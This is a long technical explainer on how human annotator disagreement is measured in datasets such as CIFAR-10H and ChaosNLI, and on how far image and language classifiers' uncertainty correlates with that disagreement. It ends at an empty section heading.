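# Human label disagreement, model uncertainty, and borderline or novel inputs

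## What does a distribution of human labels measure?

Image and text classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. A worker looks at a photograph and picks "cat" from a list, and the model is trained to give the same answer. Most datasets keep one label per item, but people who label the same item often disagree. Dataset builders long treated this disagreement as noise and removed it by taking a majority vote. Over the past decade, a growing number of researchers have instead kept and studied the individual labels.

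An item's human label distribution is the share of annotators who gave it each possible label. Annotators may disagree about the right label even when the training data determines what a model will do, and the reverse can also happen. Evidence is therefore needed for the conjecture that the items that divide people are also the ones on which a trained model is uncertain and on which training has done least to determine the model's behavior. The conjecture is plausible. If half the viewers call a blurry animal a cat and half call it a dog, a classifier will probably struggle with it too, and two equally accurate classifiers might well give different answers.

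Suppose 50 people label one small photograph, and 40 choose cat and 10 choose dog. Whoever trains a model on that picture has a choice of target. A hard label is a single answer, here "cat", the majority vote. A soft label is a probability distribution over the labels, here 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. To measure how far the 50 people disagree, most researchers compute the entropy of the vote shares:

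H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of votes for label k. For the cat picture that comes to 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Unanimity gives zero. With ten labels on offer the highest possible value is ln 10, about 2.30, and dividing by it puts the cat picture at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The division matters when comparing datasets. An even two-way split is always 0.69 nats, but that is 30 percent of the maximum with ten labels and 63 percent with three.

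A disputed item is one with high entropy, and each study sets its own threshold for "high". Entropy does not depend on which labels compete, so ten votes for "truck" would give the cat picture the same 0.50 as ten votes for "dog". Applying the same formula to a classifier's label probabilities gives the model's predictive entropy, a common measure of how uncertain its output is.

### How researchers collected the votes

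The best-known collection for images is CIFAR-10H, described by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They collected labels for all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They hired 2,571 people through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels around the picture, and the label positions were shuffled for each person. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the team excluded the 14 people who scored below 75 percent on these. That left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, ranging from 47 to 63.

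The small pictures were a deliberate choice. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that a modest number of votes would show almost no variation. CIFAR-10 also contains a fair number of images near the boundary between categories, where more carefully curated datasets keep only good specimens. So the amount of disagreement in CIFAR-10H depends partly on the resolution. (The team wanted the votes as training targets, and reported better generalisation from them.)

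The counterpart for language is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, the premise that a guitarist is playing in a band entails the hypothesis that some people are performing. In a harder case, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Out of 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

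ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of the items, 3,113 come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the other 1,532 come from a related task in which the annotator picks the likelier of two explanations for an event. Annotators had to pass a test of five easy examples and a training round. After that, about one in ten of the items they saw was a hidden test item, and the software blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75 percent. Annotators who felt uncertain were instructed to choose the best category anyway.

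For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues took from SNLI and MNLI only the items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the dataset is a poor guide to how often people disagree in general. In a pilot on 100 SNLI items where all five had agreed, the average entropy was 0.31 nats, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in the dataset. CIFAR-10H has no such filter, since it covers every image in the CIFAR-10 test set.

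Three more image collections recur in the literature, and their annotators each answered a slightly different question. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes FER+, for which ten people tagged each of roughly 35,000 grey-scale faces. Each tagger had to choose exactly one of eight emotions, even if a face looked both happy and surprised. The team also deleted any emotion that only one tagger had chosen for a face, so a nine-to-one vote appears in the data as unanimous.

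In ImageNet-16H, the experimenters added uncertainty by distorting the images. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories at four levels of noise each, producing 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, with at least six per image, and each classification came with a confidence rating of low, medium or high.

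ImageNet-ReaL corrects the test labels of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues used a group of classifiers to propose candidate labels for 50,000 images. They kept the original label where every classifier agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five raters considered up to eight candidates at a time and answered yes, no or maybe to each, with instructions to use yes or no only when 95 percent sure. A statistical model of each rater's error rate then determined which labels to keep. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and no labels for the other 3,163. An ImageNet-ReaL entry is therefore a set of acceptable labels. If a picture's set contains both "desk" and "monitor", all five raters may have agreed that it shows both, so the number of labels doesn't measure disagreement.

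The number of votes per item limits what anyone can infer from a label distribution. If the whole population would split 80 to 20 on an item, six randomly chosen people will still all give the same answer about 26 percent of the time, making the item look perfectly clear, with an entropy of zero. With 50 people, that practically never happens. Entropy estimated from few votes is too low on average, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) criticizes earlier work on disagreement for not addressing this bias. The bias has little effect on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI but more on FER+, and the entropy for a single ImageNet-16H image is only a rough estimate.

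### Why people split

The splits between labels are reproducible, at least in ChaosNLI. Nie and colleagues took 200 items from each of its three parts and collected another 100 labels per item from people who had not worked on the first round. The two crowds produced nearly the same distributions. On a distance measure that is zero for identical distributions, they were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average, while a uniform distribution over the labels was 0.30 to 0.38 from the first crowd's votes. This rules out pure chance as the cause of the splits, but not mistakes, because people can share a bad habit.

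Sometimes the item itself supports more than one answer. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a ChaosNLI example in which the premise describes "a black and white dog" running through shallow water and the hypothesis describes two dogs doing so. The vote was 44 for entailment, 42 for contradiction and 14 for neutral, presumably because the phrase can describe one two-coloured dog or a black dog and a white one. With pictures, the more common problem is that the image lacks information that was available to the photographer. Hechinger and colleagues note that some CIFAR-10H images are hard to classify simply because they are so small or poor in quality.

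Annotators can also disagree because of a flaw in the question. Some ChaosNLI items consist of two questions, but annotation guidelines for natural language inference do not define when one question contradicts another, so annotators have to improvise. In other cases, the categories overlap. ImageNet has one class for "sunglass" and another for "sunglasses", and separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook". Beyer and colleagues found that about 29 percent of the images they relabelled either show several objects or belong to a category with such a synonym. In a newer and more thorough effort, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that 33.3 percent of test images have more than one correct label and that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong.

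Disagreement can also come from the annotators. Two people may consistently apply different standards, so that one always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does. People also make mistakes when they get tired, skim, or hit the wrong button. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) reserves the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers and treats slips of attention separately, as errors. The share of disagreement caused by error varies by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people judge the answers of AI systems. Annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

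These causes need different fixes. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation work. They argue that unclear instructions need rewriting, that an item with too little information needs reprocessing or removal, and that retraining the annotators will help with neither problem. Managers often misidentify the cause. They cite a study of managers who took widespread low agreement as proof of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although a bad task was the likelier explanation.

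Vote counts alone don't show why annotators disagreed. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) manually examined several hundred ChaosNLI items and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories. Three of their cases have almost the same vote count.

| Premise and hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction | Entropy (nats) | Source of the split |
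|---|---|---|---|
| Someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. Does Sir James think it absurd? | 63 / 35 / 2 | 0.74 | A nod makes agreement likely but not certain |
| "Do you have small kids" paired with "Do you have any children?" | 65 / 33 / 2 | 0.72 | The guidelines do not cover pairs of questions |
| Something sounds convincing in the mouths of white townsfolk. Do the townsfolk think so? | 68 / 27 / 5 | 0.77 | People lean towards entailment when the sentences share words |

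Only the Sir James case involves real uncertainty about the world. Better guidelines might resolve the disagreement over the pair of questions, and the townsfolk item looks like a widespread reading error. Yet the entropies are all within 0.05 of one another. Sorting disagreements by cause is hard even for experts. The two annotators who did it both had graduate training in linguistics, and their agreement score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

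Conversely, low entropy does not rule out ambiguity, because annotators can converge on one reading of a sentence that has two. In one example, the premise states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty. The hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report", though the premise mentions no report. Strictly, the hypothesis does not follow, but 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment.

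Jiang and de Marneffe also describe how the same vote share can arise in two ways. In the Sir James case, each reader may think agreement about 63 percent likely, so the vote share roughly matches each individual's belief. In other items, annotators split into camps that are each sure of their own reading, and 63 percent matches nobody's belief. A forced choice produces the same numbers in both situations. The confidence ratings in ImageNet-16H help distinguish them, as does the format that Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) used in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, where annotators of digit images answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits separately. Annotators could also reject all ten, so an image could come out as "not a digit", whereas CIFAR-10H had no "none of these" option.

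Getting at the causes takes repeated judgments by the same person. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to show why. The tendency of annotator i to give the correct label for item j on occasion t is a sum:

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for how hard the item is for everyone, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable habits, and σᵢⱼₜ for the annotator's state at the time. For tasks where people can reasonably differ, Chew and colleagues add a term δᵢⱼ for the annotator's own settled reading of that item. One round of voting gives only one answer per person per item, which can't distinguish a settled reading (δ) from a momentary lapse (σ). A lapse will tend to go away if the same person is asked again two months later.

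Their test data come close to that design. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote down their reasons, then returned two months later to judge all the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 between people and 0.22 between rounds. When they instead counted only answers that the same annotator later rejected, the standard deviation between items fell to 0.05 and the one between people rose to 1.19. Four people are a small sample for estimating how people differ, but changing only the definition of the right answer took items from the main source of "error" to almost none of it.

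Few studies ask the same people to label the same items twice. Harvey and colleagues report a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers measured whether annotators agree with themselves. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, the two datasets used in most of the work on human and model uncertainty, have no second round of labels from the same people. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns that without a second round, the reasoning easily becomes circular, because researchers take variation as evidence that a task is subjective and then use the subjectivity to explain the variation.

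### Borderline, atypical and out-of-distribution inputs

The conjecture also needs some care on the model's side, because an input can be troublesome for a model in several ways.

A borderline input lies near the boundary between two or more categories, like the blurry animal that might be a cat or a dog. An atypical input comes from a part of the training distribution with few examples. If nearly all the bird pictures in a training set show small birds on branches, a close-up of an ostrich is atypical, even though it is clearly a bird. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training distribution does not cover. Peterson and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test set from distant relatives of the CIFAR-10 categories. They put zebras under "horse", for example, and a zebra is new to a classifier trained only on ordinary horses. A distribution shift is a difference of these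 kinds between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

"Borderline" describes only the input and the categories, while the other two terms describe a relation between the input and a particular training set. Annotators know nothing about the training set, and they have seen plenty of ostriches and zebras. Given the ten CIFAR-10 labels, most people would probably put a zebra under "horse", so the votes would show little disagreement on an input for which the training data offer little guidance. With the blurry animal, people can disagree even though training has settled what the model will do. If the training set holds thousands of similar blurs, half labeled "cat" and half labeled "dog", a model can learn quite precisely that the odds are even.

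A rare animal may also be hard to name. An image with no correct label on the list may scatter the votes simply because people have to choose one. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8 percent of ImageNet's test images contain no object from any of its thousand classes.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually sort a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that more training data of the same kind would not remove. *JUCAL* (2026) attributes it to randomness in how the data arise, such as noisy labels, or to overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Knowing the exact probability of every label for an input would leave no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if the probabilities were 50-50. Researchers have formulas for splitting a model's total uncertainty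 into these two parts.

Researchers usually treat human disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) gives the reasoning. If annotators who are perfectly reliable and perfectly confident still give different labels, the uncertainty must lie in the thing they are labelling. Collecting more votes also measures a 60-40 split more precisely without shrinking it, which is how aleatoric uncertainty should behave. Some researchers now build this assumption into their methods. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses annotator disagreement to train a model's aleatoric estimate, and *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) uses it to evaluate one.

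Real annotators are not perfectly reliable. Vasilakes and colleagues treat annotators' reliability and confidence as separate sources of uncertainty, but a bare vote count mixes both with the other sources. Some disagreement comes from annotators' ignorance. Beyer and colleagues noticed that ordinary raters often could not tell ImageNet's animal classes apart, so for pictures of animals they counted the original label, which drew indirectly on expert websites, as a sixth vote. If five laypeople split over two breeds of terrier and a dog breeder would not, the uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from the laypeople's lack of knowledge.

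Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on what kind of data is added. A sharper photograph of the same animal will settle whether a blur in a 32-pixel photograph is a cat, but more 32-pixel photographs will not. *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, the standard example of chance, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) states the point as a theorem and constructs a case in which the uncertainty is not aleatoric, no amount of data from the setting where the model will operate reduces it, and a single observation of another kind removes it completely. That case fits neither of the usual categories, aleatoric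 uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty that more data can reduce.

Researchers also define epistemic uncertainty in different ways. Training might narrow the possibilities to two models, one certain that a picture shows a cat and the other certain that it shows a dog. *Position* (2025) asks whether epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum or its minimum. It is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. Some researchers use a third definition, how well the training data support the prediction. Whether a study finds that human disagreement goes with a model's epistemic uncertainty can therefore depend on which of these quantities the researchers computed.

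## Are image classifiers less certain about the pictures people disagree on?

On average they are, but the link is weak. Most image classifiers learn from hard labels, which don't show which pictures people would disagree on. If such a classifier is less certain about a disputed picture, the uncertainty must come from something else, such as training pictures that look alike but have different labels. The usual test computes the correlation between human disagreement and the classifier's predictive entropy across pictures. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

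### Correlations picture by picture

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, ran this test on CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and CIFAR-N, which has crowd labels for CIFAR-10's training pictures but far fewer votes per picture. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained ResNet18, a small standard network, on 80 percent of the pictures and tested it on the rest. For ImageNet-16H, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, a larger network, on the undistorted photographs and tested it on the distorted ones that people had labelled. They trained every model with ten random seeds.

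They estimated the networks' uncertainty in six ways. The baseline was ordinary training plus Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a picture through the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. A deep ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks. EUAT and CALS change the training. EUAT raises uncertainty where the network is wrong and lowers it where the network is right, while CALS gives extra weight to harder examples, class by class. The last two methods work on a network that is already trained. Isotonic regression adjusts the network's confidence to match how often it is right, and DEUP tries to estimate epistemic uncertainty directly.

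| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with dropout | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| EUAT | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| CALS | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary training, with some soft labels | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Mendes and colleagues expected a strong correlation and concluded that there was none. But leaving DEUP and the soft labels aside, their table shows weak positive correlations of 0.21 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.30 to 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, and they report statistical significance on both datasets. Only CIFAR-N shows no correlation. The CIFAR-10H result doesn't seem to depend on the small training set, since Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 for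 eight other networks trained on CIFAR-10's full training set.

A correlation this weak is not much use for finding disputed pictures. If predictive entropy and human disagreement both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.24, the tenth of the pictures with the highest entropy would include about 19 percent of the most disputed tenth. A random tenth would include 10 percent. Even with a correlation of 0.35, the figure would be only 24 percent.

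DEUP's near-zero correlation with human disagreement may not be a failure. If human disagreement is mostly aleatoric, as researchers usually assume, a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should correlate only weakly with it. But a bad estimate would also have a correlation near zero, so we can't tell from this result whether DEUP's estimate is good.

Mendes and colleagues also split the pictures by difficulty. They called a picture easy if people's combined answer and the model's answer both matched the official label, medium if only the people's did, and difficult if the people's did not. Without DEUP, the correlations on CIFAR-10H were 0.19 to 0.22 for easy pictures, 0 to 0.05 for medium ones and 0.20 to 0.32 for difficult ones. On ImageNet-16H they were, in the same order, 0.17 to 0.22, 0.01 to 0.10 and 0.19 to 0.30.

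Mendes and colleagues saw no clear pattern, but the correlation is lowest in the medium group for every method on both datasets. When a network gets a picture wrong that people get right, its uncertainty is almost unrelated to how much people disagreed. A human check would catch these mistakes most easily. The methods were tested on the same pictures, so their results aren't independent evidence, and the paper doesn't give the group sizes.

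### Why accuracy follows disagreement more closely

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained thirteen classifiers on the CIFAR-N labels, with methods designed to handle labelling mistakes. They then ranked pictures by how hard people found them, using the entropy of the votes and the average time people spent labelling each picture. Both measures came from CIFAR-10H, which has labelling times and far more votes per picture. As disagreement and labelling time rose, the accuracy of both the classifiers and people fell. Liu and colleagues call both relations strong, but they show them as curves and give no coefficient.

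The relation was much weaker in the other direction. As the classifiers' confidence rose, their accuracy climbed steeply, but people's accuracy on the same pictures hardly moved (a slope of 0.11, compared with 1 for the classifiers). People did better than the classifiers on the pictures with the lowest machine confidence. In one test, Liu and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier that was 85.0 percent accurate with a single annotator who was 81.9 percent accurate. Using the annotator's answer whenever the classifier had low confidence raised accuracy to about 90 percent. This would not have worked if people had struggled with the same pictures the classifier was unsure about.

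Accuracy falls as human disagreement rises, while confidence on individual pictures is only weakly related to it. Averaging is one reason both can be true. A classifier is either right or wrong about one picture, so accuracy only becomes a rate over a group of pictures, and averaging over a group removes most of the variation between individual pictures. Suppose the correlation between human disagreement and predictive entropy is 0.22 across single pictures, and someone sorts 10,000 pictures into ten equal groups by human disagreement. Entropy varies widely within each group, but averaging over 1,000 pictures cancels out most of that variation. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation between the ten pairs of group averages is about 0.99. A plot of those averages would show a near-perfect relation, although disagreement accounts for only 5 percent of the variation in entropy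 between single pictures.

The results from Mendes and colleagues show signs of the same effect. With ordinary training on ImageNet-16H, the correlation is 0.34 over all pictures but only 0.22, 0.08 and 0.29 within the easy, medium and difficult groups. Part of the overall correlation probably comes from differences between the groups, since Mendes and colleagues found that people and networks were both more uncertain on harder pictures.

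A network can also make more mistakes on disputed pictures without becoming less confident, so that its accuracy falls while its predictive entropy stays the same. If the official label is one person's judgement, accuracy has to fall on disputed pictures, because when opinion splits 60 to 40, no classifier can match a randomly chosen person more than 60 percent of the time on average.

The link between accuracy and human agreement can also disappear on unusual pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), ten people made two-way choices about images generated to target particular models. Even when all ten agreed, the four models matched them only 45 to 55 percent of the time on average, which is about chance.

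### Human-like uncertainty without human votes

A classifier might learn which pictures are ambiguous without ever seeing a split vote if it also learned what pictures normally look like. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this with joint energy-based models. An ordinary classifier computes a score f(x)[y] for each label y of a picture x, and converts the scores into probabilities. A joint energy-based model uses the same scores twice:

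p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

p(x) ∝ Σ exp(f(x)[y])

The first line is the usual classifier, with the sum over all the labels. The second gives the probability of the picture, up to a constant. Discriminative training uses the first line and raises the score of the correct label relative to the other labels. Generative training uses the second and raises the scores of real pictures relative to pictures drawn from the model. A weight α sets the mix of the two, from 0 for purely discriminative to 1 for purely generative.

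Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at eleven values of α, without using the CIFAR-10H votes, and then compared its output with those votes. Their main measure was cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the share of people who chose label k and qₖ is the model's probability for that label. If 80 percent of people call a picture a cat and 20 percent call it a dog, a model that gives 0.99 to cat and 0.01 to dog has a cross-entropy of 0.93. A model that gives 0.8 to cat and 0.2 to dog has a cross-entropy of 0.50, the lowest possible value for this picture.

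The models matched the human votes most closely at α = 0.8. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues, the purely discriminative models captured the label people chose most often but too little of their uncertainty, while the purely generative models learned the categories less well. A model trained without soft labels can therefore match human votes more closely than an ordinary classifier does.

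It is less clear that the α = 0.8 model was unsure about the pictures people disagree on, because cross-entropy also improves when an overconfident model becomes less confident about everything. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) separated the two effects on language data. Mixing the same amount of uncertainty into every training label cut the models' average divergence from the human votes from 0.226 to 0.175, but the correlation between model entropy and human entropy stayed at about 0.48. Chang Ortega and colleagues measured accuracy and how closely the model matched the votes, but not whether its uncertainty correlated with human disagreement across pictures. They suggest that people disagree about statistically unusual pictures, which p(x) would pick up, but say this interpretation still needs testing.

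Adjusting a model's probabilities after training can also move them towards or away from people's. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, studied visual question answering, where a model picks an answer to a question about a picture. Ten people had answered each question in their dataset and rated their confidence, and Lan and colleagues built the human distributions from those ratings. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number T before converting them into probabilities. Every prediction becomes flatter if T is above 1 and sharper if it is below 1.

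For BEiT3, the stronger of their two models, a T of 0.6 best fitted the model's confidence to its accuracy. It reduced the average gap between the two from 0.094 to 0.039, but raised the divergence from the human distributions, which would be zero for a perfect match, from 1.701 to 3.232. When they instead chose T to fit the human distributions, the best value was 2.0, which cut the divergence to 0.647. They tried nothing above 2.0, so a higher value might have done better. For the older model, LXMERT, a T of only 1.05 gave the best fit to accuracy, and this small flattening reduced the divergence from 1.886 to 1.771.

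The scoring rule probably explains why the two goals conflicted. In this benchmark, an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it. A model can therefore be well calibrated for accuracy when it is certain of an answer, even if seven of the ten people gave a different one.

Lan and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as human uncertainty rises. Before calibration, BEiT3's accuracy was 0.921 on the third of questions people were most certain about and 0.759 on the third they were least certain about. Yet its divergence from the human distributions was smaller on the least certain third (1.408, against 2.150 on the most certain third), because both people's answers and the model's probabilities were more spread out there.

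### What noise in the votes does to a correlation

Low correlations can also come from the human side, because a handful of votes gives only a rough measure of how disputed a picture is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items. If two separate crowds labelled the same pictures, the correlation between their entropies would be an estimate of it. Random error in the votes shrinks a correlation according to a standard formula, known as attenuation:

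observed r = true r × √reliability

If the true correlation is 0.50 and the human disagreement scores have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.35, which is 0.50 times the square root of 0.5 (0.71). Even a model whose uncertainty followed human disagreement perfectly could not get above 0.71. The model's uncertainty also contains random error, since retraining changes it somewhat, so the formula then uses the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The formula is only a rough guide here because it accounts for random error but not for the downward bias in entropies computed from few votes.

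The best hard-label result on ImageNet-16H is a correlation of 0.35, and that dataset has only about six votes per picture. With so few votes, the true correlation could well be 0.50, but Mendes and colleagues did not measure the reliability. On the other hand, the dataset's four levels of distortion may have raised the correlation, because they presumably made the photographs harder for both people and networks. This would explain why the correlation is higher than on CIFAR-10H despite far fewer votes.

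Noise is a weaker explanation on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per picture. The reliability would have to be as low as 0.23 for a true correlation of 0.50 to appear as 0.24. The soft-label results also count against noise as the whole explanation. When Mendes and colleagues mixed some of the human votes into the training targets, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. The votes used for comparison were as noisy as before, so the networks trained on hard labels must have been missing some information that the votes contain.

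Still, 50 votes do not remove the noise, because most CIFAR-10 pictures are clear. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), only 886 of the 10,000 pictures passed an entropy threshold of 0.25. Many of the others differ by just a vote or two, which can be accidental. If people hit the wrong button 2 percent of the time, only 36 percent of clear pictures will get 51 identical votes. Singh and Pakrashi found that 35.7 percent of the pictures in CIFAR-10H were unanimous. Some of the pictures really are ambiguous, so the slip rate must be below 2 percent, but slips could account for much of the mild disagreement. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) also addresses noise in these votes. It adds a second test that crops each picture by a known amount, to compare the model's uncertainty with a controlled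 loss of information.

Tied values are a separate problem for rank correlations, which compare only the order of the pictures. If a share t of the pictures have the same human entropy, usually zero, and there are no other ties, the highest possible rank correlation with an untied measure is √(1 − t³). For the unanimous pictures in CIFAR-10H this limit is 0.98, so ties have little effect, but it would be 0.70 if 80 percent of the pictures were tied. Ties matter more on ImageNet-ReaL. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 on that dataset for almost all methods and noted that ties keep the best achievable value below 1.

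CIFAR-N has the fewest votes per picture, four to six according to Mendes and colleagues and three according to Liu and colleagues. With three votes, the entropy can only be 0, 0.64 or 1.10 nats. But sparse votes alone can hardly explain a correlation near zero. CIFAR-N and CIFAR-10H contain the same kind of pictures, and the reliability would have to be about 0.0005 for a true correlation of 0.22 to shrink to 0.005. Either the disagreement in CIFAR-N comes almost entirely from careless labelling, or something else differed between the two tests.

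A coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 means that the classifier's predictive entropy is a poor way to find the pictures that people disputed in that dataset. The pictures that people find hard may still be the ones that classifiers tend to get wrong, because noisy votes hide part of the relation and accuracy does fall as disagreement rises. The coefficient also does not measure how far training has determined the model's answers. If a network were retrained several times, it might give a disputed picture the same confident answer each time or a different one, and its predictive entropy would be low in both cases.

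## Are language models less certain about the sentences people disagree on?

On most datasets, language models are slightly less certain about the sentences people disagree on. The correlations are about as low as those for pictures, and some are close to zero on one part of ChaosNLI. Researchers can also ask a large language model how many people would choose each label, and its estimate usually predicts disagreement better than the spread of its own answers does.

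### The first results on ChaosNLI

In 2020, Nie and colleagues tested nine classifiers on the items for which they had collected 100 votes each. All nine were BERT or similar networks, which are trained first on a large body of text and then on labelled examples of a single task. For natural language inference, those examples were more than 900,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, each with a hard label.

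They sorted the items by the entropy of the votes and divided them into bins of roughly equal size. Accuracy against the majority label was about 90 percent in the bins where people agreed most and about 50 percent where they agreed least. Most models stayed below 60 percent in the most disputed bin. For comparison, always choosing the most common label would score 54 percent on the SNLI items and 46 percent on the MNLI items.

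As with pictures, part of this fall comes from the scoring, which counts only one of several defensible answers as correct. Which answer that is depends partly on chance. If 52 percent of people would choose entailment and 48 percent neutral, most of a crowd of 100 will choose neutral about three times in ten. The original labels, which came from five votes, differed from the new majority on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items.

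The majority label from Nie and colleagues' second crowd matched the first crowd's on 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MNLI items, while the best model's answers did on only 79 and 64 percent. Chance in the voting therefore can't account for many of the models' mistakes.

To compare whole distributions, Nie and colleagues used a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is the human distribution and q is the model's:

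KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

This becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a label that many people chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q)

Nie and colleagues report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no label in common. If people split 80 to 20 between two labels and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the distance is 0.24.

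| Part of ChaosNLI | Uniform guess | Nine models | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.38 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MNLI | 0.30 | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.04 |

On MNLI, giving each of the three labels a probability of one third came slightly closer to the human votes than any of the models did. The KL divergence, which punishes overconfidence more, gave a worse picture still (0.67 to 0.88 for the models, against 0.36 for the uniform guess). Accuracy was no guide to this. DistilBERT, the least accurate model on both SNLI and MNLI, had the lowest KL divergence on both. (The KL figures also show that the average entropies of 0.31 and 0.80 that Nie and colleagues give for SNLI items are in bits. In nats they are 0.21 and 0.55.)

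The models' distance from the human votes also grew as disagreement rose. This suggests, but only indirectly, that the models stayed too confident where people split, since a model can also be far from the votes simply because it favours the wrong label.

### Confident mistakes hide disagreement

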